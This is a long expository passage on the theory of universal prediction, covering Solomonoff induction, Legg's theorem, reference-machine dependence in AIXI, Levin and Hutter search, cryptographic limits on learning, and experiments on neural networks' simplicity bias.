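A computer can approximate Solomonoff induction by running all programs in parallel and adding 2⁻ᴸ to its estimate of a string's probability whenever a program of *L* bits prints that string. This estimate never falls, and it approaches the correct value. But the estimated probability of the next digit is one such estimate divided by another, so it can rise or fall. Leike and Hutter explain that one can stop at any time and read off a preliminary answer. It will be close to the correct one if the calculation has run long enough, but nobody can know whether it has.

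Sterkenburg argues that this isn't good enough for a prediction method. Anyone who uses it needs a rule for when to stop. If a computer can follow the rule, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument defeats it. If no computer can follow the rule, the procedure isn't really usable. Allowing predictors that are computable only in a weaker sense doesn't solve the problem, because a version of the argument applies at every level of computability. Sterkenburg concludes that "there can be no universal prediction method".

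Defenders of Solomonoff induction, including Solomonoff himself, have called it a gold standard that practical methods should approximate. Sterkenburg objects that any computable predictor counts as an approximation if one chooses a suitable universal machine and suitable limits on running time. He also objects that every computable approximation loses the universal guarantee, which was the reason for admiring the ideal. He advises thinking hard about which inductive bias a practical learner has or should have.

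Approximating the ideal may still be useful despite these objections. But saying that a system "approximates Solomonoff induction" means almost nothing unless someone specifies the machine and measures how close the system comes on particular data.

### Legg's theorem

A less ambitious goal would be a predictor that learns every sequence up to some level of complexity. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg asked how simple such a predictor could be if it had unlimited time, memory and data. He defined learning a sequence as predicting every digit correctly from some point on.

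Legg proved that a predictor which learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of about *n* or more. The proof extends Putnam's construction by keeping track of program lengths:

1. Let *K* be the complexity of the predictor, which is the length of its shortest program.
2. Add a few lines of code that run the predictor again and again and print the opposite of each prediction. If these lines take *c* bits, the combined program has *K* + *c* bits. The value of *c* is the same for every predictor.
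3. The combined program prints a sequence on which the predictor is always wrong, so this sequence has a complexity of at most *K* + *c*.
4. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, this sequence must have a complexity above *n*. Therefore *K* + *c* is greater than *n*, and *K* is greater than *n* − *c*.

If the extra lines take 500 bits, for example, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 1,000,000 must have a complexity of more than 999,500.

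Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits is enough. Some programs of up to *n* bits print digits forever, and others stop or get stuck. The predictor has the number that print forever, *h*, built in. To predict the next digit, it runs all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel until *h* of them have printed more digits than the data contains. It then picks one that matches the data so far and copies its next digit. With enough data, the programs that stop or get stuck have printed too few digits to be picked, and those that print a different sequence no longer match, so the predictor picks a program that prints the true sequence.

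The method is short and simple, and the number *h* takes up nearly all of the predictor's length. The hard part is finding the right value of *h*, because no general procedure can determine which programs run forever. The amount of code is manageable, since a million bits is only 125 kilobytes, less than a typical photo.

Legg also proved that once *n* is above some threshold, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. He puts the threshold on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and machine. If a proof existed, a short program could find it by searching through all possible proofs and then print the predictor. The predictor would then have a short description, which contradicts the earlier theorem. Legg concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

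### Whether a simple learner could still be powerful

The second premise of the one-algorithm argument is that a powerful learner is simple enough to be found in a single discovery. Legg's theorem rules out a short program that is guaranteed to learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. In his words, "Elegant and highly general constructive theories of prediction simply do not exist". A short program might still be good enough in two ways.

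The tasks that matter may be a small subset of all the sequences up to complexity *n*. A simple predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself. For example, one that looks for repetition can learn a sequence that repeats the same million random digits forever. The sequence that defeats a predictor comes from a program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each prediction. Ordinary email isn't produced this way, although spammers do something similar when they test messages against a filter and rewrite the ones it catches.

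Legg found a single short predictor that can learn all sequences that don't take too long to compute. After seeing *n* digits, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It discards programs whose output doesn't match the data, takes the first remaining one in a fixed order, and predicts that program's next digit. This eventually succeeds on any sequence for which some program prints the first *n* digits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough *n*. At the 300th digit, the limit is already about 10⁹⁰ steps, far more than a real computer would need for any sequence it could keep printing at a steady pace.

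A short predictor can therefore learn every sequence that could arise in practice, if running time doesn't matter. But this predictor would take far too long on any real computer. Legg adds that his theorem still holds if the measure of complexity includes computing time, because reversing a digit takes almost no time. A fast predictor will always fail on some sequence that takes only slightly longer to produce than its own predictions. His short predictor succeeds because it uses far more time than the program that generates the data.

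The second possibility is that a short program becomes complex by absorbing other data. Legg's theorem applies to the predictor as it is when it starts predicting the sequence. If a learning algorithm of a few thousand lines has already trained on trillions of words, the relevant predictor is the trained model, whose complexity can be almost as large as that of the algorithm and the words together. The theorem then allows a very powerful predictor, even though the algorithm that someone had to discover was short.

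Complexity is necessary for Legg's guarantee, but it isn't sufficient. Pasting a million random digits into a program makes it more complex without improving its predictions. Adding text from the web would help much more, but mainly on tasks related to what people write about, and it wouldn't supply the number *h*. So a short learner with a lot of data could do well at most of what people want done without being universal. Much of its ability would then come from the data, and discovering the algorithm would be only part of the work.

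### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the formal theory, the language is a reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. Any such machine can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed length. If the interpreter takes 5,000 bits, switching machines adds at most 5,000 bits to the complexity of any data. This result, the invariance theorem, also means that the choice of machine changes the limit on Solomonoff induction's mistakes only by a constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that compression and prediction work, in this sense, with any machine.

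But the constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a machine on which a program of a few bits prints all of *Hamlet*. They could also design one with no programs shorter than a billion bits, for which the bound would allow a billion mistakes. Sterkenburg points out that for any sequence, the ratio between the probabilities that two machines assign to it "can be literally anything". Lattimore and Hutter expect such quirks to disappear in problems with more than about 1,000 inputs, if the machine is a natural one.

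The problem is worse for a system that acts as well as predicts. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, uses a universal mixture to predict the results of its actions and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how to construct, for any computable policy that brings more than a negligible reward, a reference machine that makes AIXI follow that policy, however foolish it is.

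Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1 and the chosen policy is to sit still. The machine gives high initial weight to an environment in which everything is normal while the agent sits still, but any movement leads to zero reward forever. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. If the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of this environment over an ordinary universal mixture, AIXI values moving at no more than 1/101, because moving has only a 1 in 101 chance of earning any reward. AIXI therefore sits still if doing so is worth more than 0.01.

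As long as AIXI sits still, the hell environment and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same observations, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 and AIXI never corrects its mistake. In a game that rewards correct guesses about the next digit, a similar machine could make AIXI follow a policy that is right only a third of the time, when tossing a coin would be right half the time.

This machine is not very different from the ordinary one. With odds of 100 to 1, it needs only 7 extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary machine. A predictor that only observes would soon overcome a 7-bit handicap, but an agent may never overcome it, because its choices determine which data it sees.

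According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), adding exploration can reduce the problem. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter warn that an exploring agent called BayesExp approaches the best possible average reward on any machine, but only by trying actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

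These results also weaken some earlier claims for universal agents. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives more weight to simpler environments, and which environments count as simple also depends on the reference machine. With some choices of machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Hutter had also proved that any agent that does better than AIXI in one environment does worse in another. Leike and Hutter showed that the same is true of every agent, so this result doesn't set AIXI apart.

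Markus Müller tried to solve this problem in 2010 by finding one natural reference machine. He looked for a stable ranking of universal machines based on how easily they can simulate one another, but none exists. Requiring short interpreters to and from some standard machine doesn't work either, because someone still has to choose the standard.

### Simplicity relative to available information

Ebtekar and colleagues, including Hutter, measure how accessible a piece of information is to a particular learner, instead of searching for an absolute notion of simplicity. For example, a compressed file of *Hamlet* is shorter than the full text. A command that downloads the play is shorter still, but it works only on a computer with internet access. For someone who has memorised the play, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough to reproduce it.

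They use "information vantage point" to mean everything a learner already has access to. In the formal version, the reference machine has an extra tape that holds all this information, and programs can read any part of it. Solomonoff induction then works as before, with a program's weight halving for each extra bit of length. If the tape holds an interpreter for a better programming language, a short program can find it and use it, so the original choice of machine matters much less. But more information on the tape isn't always better. A library of every possible 410-page book would be useless, because directions to the right book would be as long as the book.

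The new bound depends on how much information about the data was already in the rival's code. To measure this, let *A* be roughly the number of bits needed to describe the data using only the tape, and let *B* be the number needed if the rival's code is available as well. The predictor's regret against the rival is at most *A* − *B*, plus a constant that depends only on the reference machine.

The proof starts with a universal mixture that has the rival's code on its tape. A short program can run that code, so this mixture is at most a constant worse than the rival. The actual predictor's only other disadvantage is that it doesn't have the code, which makes it a further *A* − *B* bits worse.

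Suppose the 1,000-bit rival consists of 100 bits of information about who sends the user spam and 900 bits of random digits that its program happens to use. The original bound allows a regret of 1,000 bits, while the new one allows about 100 because the random digits are unrelated to the emails. If the tape already contains the information about senders, the rival has almost no advantage left.

Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a small program can't create information of this kind. On average, the amount of information about the data in the code that a program generates is at most the program's length plus a constant, even if the program uses random numbers. A random program might happen to contain next year's sports results, but nobody has a reliable way to write one that does.

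On this account, a specialised method beats the ideal general learner only if its code contains information about the data that the general learner can't get. A protein program, for example, might have an advantage because it includes a large database of known structures. If the general learner can download the same database and has unlimited computing time, that advantage shrinks to roughly the length of the download command.

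This is a good answer to the problem of choosing a machine, since real learners start from different information and nobody should expect them to make the same predictions. It doesn't overcome Putnam's argument, because the new predictor isn't computable either. It also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, and Ebtekar and colleagues say only that no realistic alternative would be substantially better. They offer the bound as practical advice mainly for general systems with far more computing power than their specialised rivals.

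Their theory also applies to algorithmic discoveries such as the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. The transformer is easy to obtain now but would have seemed inaccessible in 1960. Yet researchers worked it out through mathematical reasoning and experiments on existing data, and Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that with infinite computation to search for good predictors, "perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer". They leave open how much of its design is a historical accident and how much follows from the task of predicting language. If the ideal learner could find such designs itself, people's discoveries of them mostly save computing time.

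## What universality costs in computing time

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, but since the 1970s theorists have described universal methods that a computer can run, with guarantees about their speed. Some fit on less than a page, but none is practical.

### Levin's universal search

Leonid Levin published the first of these methods in 1973. It applies to problems whose answers are easy to check. For example, finding two large primes that multiply to a given 600-digit number is hard, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying. Levin's method runs every possible program in parallel, checks each output, and stops at the first correct answer.

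Levin search gives a program of *L* bits a 2⁻ᴸ share of the running time, so each extra bit halves the share. The search therefore takes at most 2ᴸ times as long as running the program alone and checking its answer (Hutter, 2002, *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*). If a 10-bit program needs one second for both, Levin search needs at most 1,024 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

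The factor 2ᴸ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so Levin search is as fast as any method, up to a constant factor. If the best program's running time grows with the square of the input's length, Levin search's running time does too.

But useful programs are longer than 10 bits. For a program of 100 bits, about as much information as 12 characters of text, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰. If that program takes a microsecond, the search could take 40 quadrillion years, about 3 million times the age of the universe. Hutter mentions that Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues have used Levin search successfully on rather difficult machine-learning problems, but says it needs careful handling.

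### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter found a way to avoid the huge multiplying factor. The user supplies a formal specification of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it. Hutter's algorithm then looks for a faster program, together with a proof that it gives the same answers within a stated time. It does three things in parallel:

1. It spends 10% of its computing time going through all possible proofs. Whenever a proof shows that some program is correct and runs within some time limit, it adds the program to a list.
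2. It spends another 10% calculating what those limits are for the current input.
3. It spends the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far. If the program doesn't finish, it starts again with twice as many steps and whichever program is then the best.

If *t* is the proven time limit of any correct program, Hutter's algorithm finishes within

5*t* + *d* × (time to calculate *t*) + *c*

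where *d* and *c* depend on the program but not on the input. Hutter's example is multiplying two tables of *n* by *n* numbers. The standard method takes about 2*n*³ steps. Nobody knew whether a method taking only about *n*² log *n* steps existed. If one does, and has a suitable proof, then on large enough tables Hutter's algorithm is only about five times slower, even though nobody has found the method.

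The difficulty is the constant *c*, which covers the search for the proof and doubles with every bit of the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, Hutter's bound on *c* is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. He calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous". The algorithm needs to search only once for each problem, because the proofs don't depend on the input, but even one search would take far too long.

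The algorithm also does not help with poorly specified problems, as Hutter points out. Most learning tasks are poorly specified. For example, nobody has a formal definition of spam that could be used to prove a filter correct.

### Choosing among all learning programs

Cross-validation can test a spam filter even if nobody can prove the filter correct. Nakkiran (2021), in *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws*, used cross-validation to turn Levin's idea into a learner. Given *n* examples, the learner takes the first log *n* programs from a list of all programs, shortest first. It trains each one on 99% of the examples, stopping any that exceeds a time limit. It then tests the resulting models on the other 1% and keeps the best.

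With enough training examples, this learner does about as well as any learning program that runs within the time limit, and it takes only slightly longer. That includes programs nobody has written yet. Nakkiran mentions a fine-tuned copy of the language model GPT-3 and whatever methods researchers might present at a conference in 2035.

But "enough examples" is an enormous number. After a million emails, the learner has tried at most 20 programs, none longer than four bits. The number of emails it would need to reach a particular 100-bit program has more than 10²⁹ digits.

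The guarantee doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, Nakkiran explains, because it fixes the task and the rival program first, and then allows as many examples as needed. Nakkiran calls the learner a theoretical curiosity and asks how else to measure progress in learning, since optimal long-run rates are so easy to obtain.

### Neural networks that emulate other learners

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its connections) to reduce its error. Stochastic gradient descent bases each adjustment on one example or a small batch of examples.

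Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that this procedure is universal in one sense. If any method can learn a class of functions in polynomial time, a suitably constructed network, trained on one example at a time, can learn it to practically the same accuracy. Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*³. The network's size and number of training steps are also polynomial.

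The proof constructs a network that works as a computer running some other learning algorithm. Parts of the network carry out that algorithm's calculations and are designed so that training doesn't disturb them. Other parts act as memory, and training changes their weights in a controlled way. Each new example sets off a round of calculation, and the resulting weight changes store the information the algorithm needs for later examples.

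Gradient descent changes nothing when the network's prediction is already correct, so the emulated algorithm would learn from a skewed sample of the examples. Abbe and Sandon solve this problem by adding random bits to each example.

The starting weights contain the learning algorithm but not the answer, because the same network works for every function in the class. If the emulated algorithm solves linear equations, the network learns by solving linear equations, and gradient descent only updates the memory. An ordinary network starts with random weights and has no such algorithm built in, so we can infer little from the theorem about what it will learn. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to replace a learning algorithm with a network that emulates it. But their theorem does show that any proof that deep learning cannot learn some learnable task must make assumptions about how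 the network is initialized or trained.

### Parity functions

The same paper proves limits under such assumptions. Suppose each email has 100 yes/no features, and each feature appears in a random half of emails, independently of the others. An email is spam if it has an odd number of the features on a secret list of 50, a rule called a parity function. A program built to assume the rule is a parity function can work out the list from slightly more than 100 examples by solving linear equations.

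Full gradient descent, which averages over all possible emails before each change, does much worse. Every wrong list of features gives the right answer on exactly half of all emails, even a list that includes 49 of the 50 features. Getting closer to the right list therefore doesn't improve the score, and the average over all emails gives almost no hint about how to change the list.

Abbe and Sandon prove that for large enough *n*, no network of polynomial size can learn parities by full gradient descent in fewer than 2 to the power *n*/10 steps. The proof allows any starting weights, but it limits the size of each step and assumes that each step includes a tiny amount of random noise. Parities over short lists of features are easier to learn because there are fewer possible lists. With 100 features, there are only 161,700 lists of three, compared with about 10²⁹ lists of 50. Full gradient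 descent can learn parities efficiently only if the length of the list stays fixed as *n* grows.

This proof need not apply to a network that trains on one example at a time, because a single example retains details that averaging removes. The specially constructed network uses those details to learn parities. Ordinary networks seem to gain little from them. An earlier paper, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018), describes an experiment with images of a 13 × 13 grid with randomly blackened squares, labeled by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. A network with three hidden layers, trained on 1,000 images, learned those images but did no better than guessing on new ones. The network was small and had little data, but Abbe and Sandon conjecture that the failure is general for networks that start with random weights.

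They expect photographs to be much easier to learn than parities. The objects in a photo are correlated with whether it was taken outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network probably already computes something slightly correlated with the colour of that pixel, and gradient descent can strengthen that correlation.

### Why cryptography limits every efficient learner

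Parities defeat one way of training networks, but a program that solves linear equations learns them easily. Secure ciphers would defeat every efficient learner.

A cipher scrambles a number using a secret key. Suppose emails are numbered, and each one is spam if the scrambled version of its number begins with the digit 1. Anyone with the key can calculate these labels quickly, using a small circuit of logic gates. Cryptographers want such a cipher to be a pseudorandom function, meaning that no efficient program without the key can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses.

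Suppose an efficient learner studied some of the labels and then predicted new ones with 51% accuracy. No learner can do that with coin tosses. Anyone could then use the learner to tell the cipher from coin tosses, so the cipher would not be pseudorandom. Therefore, if pseudorandom functions exist, no efficient learner can do noticeably better than chance on all small circuits.

The learner has enough data but not enough time. With a 128-bit key, about 140 labels will almost always rule out every key except the right one. A learner with unlimited time could try every key, but at a trillion keys per second this would take about 10¹⁹ years.

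Putnam and Legg needed a separate hard sequence for each predictor. The cipher is a bigger problem because it gives a single family of functions that no efficient learner can learn, and the labels are quick to calculate. This is consistent with Abbe and Sandon's theorem, since their network only matches what some efficient method can learn.

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that cryptographers build tools of this kind from one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. If P = NP, a program could quickly find the smallest circuit that fits any set of examples, and this limit on learning would disappear.

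On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released four papers with results that an internal version of its model Claude had found. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack two recent encryption standards, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). The attack would need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers support the security of this type of encryption.

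*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also have unpublished findings, which led the US National Security Agency to urge an immediate move to newer encryption. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal article that describes these findings as previously unknown weaknesses in current systems, but adds that government agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat to cryptography".

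None of this changes much for learning theory. The limit on learners requires only that some pseudorandom function exists, so it would still hold if many particular ciphers were broken. The advice to switch to newer encryption also makes sense only if secure encryption is possible. No one has proved that pseudorandom functions exist, but the published results give no reason to abandon the assumption.

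### What a learner can find in limited time

Finzi and colleagues propose a way to measure how much structure a learner can find in some data within a time limit. They score each program that predicts the data within the limit by adding its length in bits to the average total loss of its predictions. The length of the program with the lowest score is their measure of structure, which they call "epiplexity". That program's loss is the "time-bounded entropy", the part of the data that looks random to any learner with that limit.

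A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because the best program assigns heads a 50% probability every time. Their time-bounded entropy is about a million bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a polynomial-time learner, the output of a pseudorandom generator has nearly the same epiplexity and time-bounded entropy as coin tosses, even though a short program produced it from a short random key.

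They also trained neural networks on data from cellular automata. In these systems, each cell in a row is on or off, and a fixed rule determines its next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. The networks saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They quickly learned to do this for rule 15 but made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly with more computation, and they extracted far more structure than from the other two. Kolmogorov complexity barely distinguishes these cases, because the programs that generate the data are equally short.

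More computing power can also change which solution is best. In another experiment with rule 54, networks with limited computation appeared to rely on a growing stock of patterns, such as shapes that move along the row and collide. Above a certain amount of computation, networks that worked through the intermediate steps suddenly did better, probably because they could apply the simple rule over and over. Finzi and colleagues consider this case unusual, and expect extra computation to reveal more structure when the data is natural and computing budgets are realistic.

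In a comparison of equal amounts of natural data, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random at that limit, mostly the exact values of pixels. This may help explain why training on text has produced broader abilities than training on images. But epiplexity measures only the amount of structure in data, and that structure may not be useful for a particular task.

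Ebtekar and colleagues' theory gives the learner unlimited time, and they suggest this work as a starting point for a version with time limits. They note a trade-off between using less computing time and needing fewer examples, and leave open how best to balance the two.

### What a useful discovery would have to change

Levin search has existed since 1973 and Hutter's algorithm since 2002, and neither caused a jump in AI. For the one-algorithm argument to hold, the discovery would therefore have to greatly reduce the computing time that learning takes on the tasks people actually have, not just provide a short algorithm with a universal guarantee.

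A better inductive bias could do this. In Levin search, the computing time depends on how many bits it takes to write the solution in the chosen programming language. If someone found a language in which the 100-bit program from the earlier example took only 40 bits, the search would need at most 2⁴⁰ microseconds, or about 13 days, instead of 40 quadrillion years. No language can shorten every program this way, so the time saved depends on whether the solutions people need have enough in common.

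## Experiments on whether real data and neural networks favour the same simple patterns

According to Wolpert's formula, a learner's expected score depends on how well it does on the problems that actually occur. The no-free-lunch theorems don't determine which problems those are, so only measurements can show whether one inductive bias suits many of them. If seemingly unrelated kinds of data, such as spam, photographs, flight delays and speech, all have short descriptions, a learner that prefers short descriptions could do well on all of them.

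In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue that real datasets are far simpler than randomly chosen ones, and that neural networks have a matching simplicity bias, meaning that they favour patterns with short descriptions. Their experiments test the data and the networks separately.

### Compressing real data

Compressing a dataset gives an upper limit on its Kolmogorov complexity. Goldblum and colleagues used an ordinary compression program to reduce a large set of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. When they shuffled the data at random first, the compressed file was 837 megabytes. Shuffling keeps the contents but destroys their order, so the smaller size must have come from patterns in the order. For LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks, the two figures were 8.4 and 9.7 gigabytes.

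Learners usually have to predict labels, and labels can be compressible too. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same photographs, and the sender wants to transmit their labels. The sender can transmit a trained classifier first, followed by whatever the receiver needs to correct its mistakes. With a technique called arithmetic coding, a label to which the classifier gave probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so confident correct predictions cost almost nothing. Goldblum and colleagues turn this into an inequality:

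*K*(*Y*|*X*) / *n* ≤ CE / ln 2 + (*K*(*p*) + 2 log₂ *K*(*p*) + *c*) / *n*

*K*(*Y*|*X*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the labels *Y* from the inputs *X*. There are *n* examples, *p* is now the classifier, and *c* is a small constant. CE is the cross-entropy, the classifier's average loss in natural logarithms, and dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits. The remaining terms are the bits needed to describe the classifier.

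CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Without a classifier, each label takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so the full set takes about 166,000 bits. Suppose a classifier's loss averages half a bit per label, or 25,000 bits in total, and its parameters compress to 20,000 bits. The code that Goldblum and colleagues used to build and run their networks took about 2.5 kilobytes, which is another 20,000 bits. The term 2 log₂ *K*(*p*) adds 31 bits. The total is about 65,000 bits, or 39% of the length without a classifier. Fewer than one in 10 to the power 30,000 of all possible labellings have a description this short.

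A network can't get around the inequality by memorising the labels, because its description would then have to contain them. The inequality also leads to another no-free-lunch theorem. Random labels almost never compress, so no classifier of limited size can do much better than chance on a large enough set of them.

Goldblum and colleagues needed networks with short descriptions, so they let training adjust only a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, instead of every weight separately, and then rounded those numbers. They used the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a range of tables from a public archive. In each table they made all classes equally common, so that a network couldn't succeed just by guessing the most frequent one. The labels of most tables compressed to well below their original size. So did the image labels, which were therefore almost certainly not drawn uniformly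 at random.

These results are only upper limits on the data's complexity. Goldblum and colleagues expect real data to be much simpler than their compression methods can show, and they acknowledge that datasets they didn't test might be different.

The limits are useless for small datasets. Writing out 500 labels in ten classes takes about 1,660 bits, but the network's code alone takes 20,000. In a programming language with a built-in command for that network, the code would be very short, and the same 500 labels might count as compressible. So the choice of language can matter more than the data when there are few examples.

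### Image networks on tables

Compressible data help a learner only if it favours the patterns in those data. Goldblum and colleagues therefore tested convolutional networks on data they weren't designed for. These networks apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image, which suits photographs because neighbouring pixels are related and an object can appear anywhere.

They turned each row of a table into a small image, with one pixel for each feature. Some tables were about airline delays, and others about which advertisements people click on. The closeness of two pixels had no meaning. For example, the pixel for the day of the week might be next to the one for the length of the flight. The networks still learned to predict the labels of new rows.

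Goldblum and colleagues also calculated how badly such a network could do on new data. With probability 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples is at most its error rate on the training examples plus

√((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*))

where *K* is the length of the network's description in bits. For a description of 10,000 bits and a million examples, the extra error is at most about 6 percentage points, with 99% confidence. With only 10,000 examples it could be 59 points, so the guarantee would be worthless. On the tables they tested, the guarantee was close enough to the measured error for them to conclude that simplicity almost entirely explained the networks' success.

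However, the networks had to be simple because training could adjust so few numbers. The experiment shows that simple solutions exist and generalise, but ordinary training might find more complicated ones. It also doesn't show that image networks are a good choice for tables. They beat chance despite being unsuited to tables, which is evidence of shared structure, but a better design could still do much better.

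### Simple sequences in language models

Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether language models favour simple continuations. They generated number sequences from short formulas that use addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, the formula (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to more complex sequences, roughly as Solomonoff induction would. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences higher probabilities than the smallest did.

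GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from its training data, since people write 2, 4, 6, 8 far more often than patternless numbers. To separate the effect of training from that of design, Goldblum and colleagues also tested untrained versions of GPT-2, an earlier model, with random weights. They used these networks to generate a million sequences of ten binary digits, and measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. The networks produced simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones.

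For sequences of 100 digits, the networks' design had a small effect on average complexity. The mean was 98.36 for coin tosses and about 98.0 for untrained networks. Trained versions of GPT-2 had means between 46 and 61. With 100,000 sequences from each source, even the difference of 0.36 between coin tosses and untrained networks is statistically certain. This small difference could still reflect a strong preference, because the mean would also fall by 0.36 if about one sequence in 270 consisted of a single repeated digit, which almost never happens with coin tosses. Even so, most of the trained models' preference for repetition came from training.

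An untrained network can predict the next digit of a simple sequence better than chance. Its average accuracy over all sequences of ten digits must still be exactly 50% by Wolpert's theorem, so it does worse than chance on some complex ones.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had already found a similar bias in simpler networks. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), they chose a small network's weights at random and found that the functions it computed most often were all simple. *Neural Redshift* (2024) points out that experiments with random weights can separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training method, which experiments on trained networks can't do. It also emphasises that networks with this bias can still represent complex functions.

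A partial explanation is that simple functions correspond to more settings of the weights than complex ones do. If a function needs only a few of a network's units, many of the other weights can vary without changing the output. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that a disproportionate share of a wide network's weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. They add that nobody has shown this preference extends to short programs in general.

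### Weakening the bias on purpose

If simplicity bias helps networks generalise, weakening it should make them generalise less well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this using an older type of network unit for which the spread of the random starting weights controls the strength of the bias. The network strongly favours simple functions when the spread is small, but when it is large the bias is weaker and small changes to the input can produce very different outputs.

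Their main test resembles the earlier example of emails with three yes/no features, but it uses seven features, which gives 128 possible inputs. There are 2¹²⁸ possible labellings of these inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They trained each network on 64 of the inputs until it made no mistakes on them, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ labellings fit the training data perfectly, but nearly all of them are useless on the test inputs.

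When the correct labelling was simple, the networks with the strong bias made far fewer errors than those with the weaker bias. A learner that picked at random among the labellings that fit the training data did no better than chance. All the learners did badly when the correct labelling was very complex. Mingard and colleagues measured complexity with a method similar to those used in file compressors, and other measures gave similar results.

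Mingard and colleagues estimate that even these more weakly biased networks, with random weights, were about 10²⁵ times more likely to compute one of the simplest functions than an average one. This bias was still too weak, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each function's probability also halves with each bit, the two effects cancel, and simple and complex functions have about the same total probability. But if the probability falls by only 30% per bit, functions that are 100 bits more complex have about 400 trillion times as much total probability as the simple ones. The network will then almost always fit the training data with a complex function. A 2023 version of the paper includes a proof that the bias disappears completely in the most chaotic limit.

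Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the functions learned in training would be. They multiplied the probability that a random network computes a function by the chance that this function fits all the training examples. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a chance of 0.9⁶⁴, or about 1 in 850, of fitting 64 randomly chosen examples. Their predictions closely matched the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned. This suggests that in these small networks, most of the bias comes from the architecture and starting weights rather than gradient descent.

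The researchers also found that networks with a weaker bias generalised worse on photographs from CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits from MNIST. When they made the labelling more complex by replacing a quarter or half of the correct labels with wrong ones, the advantage of the stronger bias shrank.

This is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success, because the researchers changed the bias themselves. But Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all. They treat why some networks generalise better than others as a separate question, and they say that architecture and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples, such as mirrored photographs) can make a big difference. They also think that much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 probably comes from biases that arise during training. Since nearly all standard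 networks favour simple functions, that preference can't explain much of the difference between a mediocre network and an excellent one.

### Text models on images and sound

A stricter test of shared structure is whether a model trained on one kind of data can predict another. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues gave images and speech to language models trained almost entirely on text. They cut photographs into small greyscale patches and recordings into short pieces, and converted both into characters the models could read. They used the models' predictions to compress the data by arithmetic coding.

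The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original, not counting the size of the model. PNG is an image format, FLAC is an audio format, and LZMA2 is a general-purpose compression method. The small transformer was trained only on Wikipedia.

| Method | Images | Speech | Wikipedia | Random data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 48.0 | 21.0 | 8.3 | 100.8 |
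| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 53.4 | 23.1 | 8.9 | 103.2 |
| Small transformer (3.2 million) | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.0 | 224.0 |
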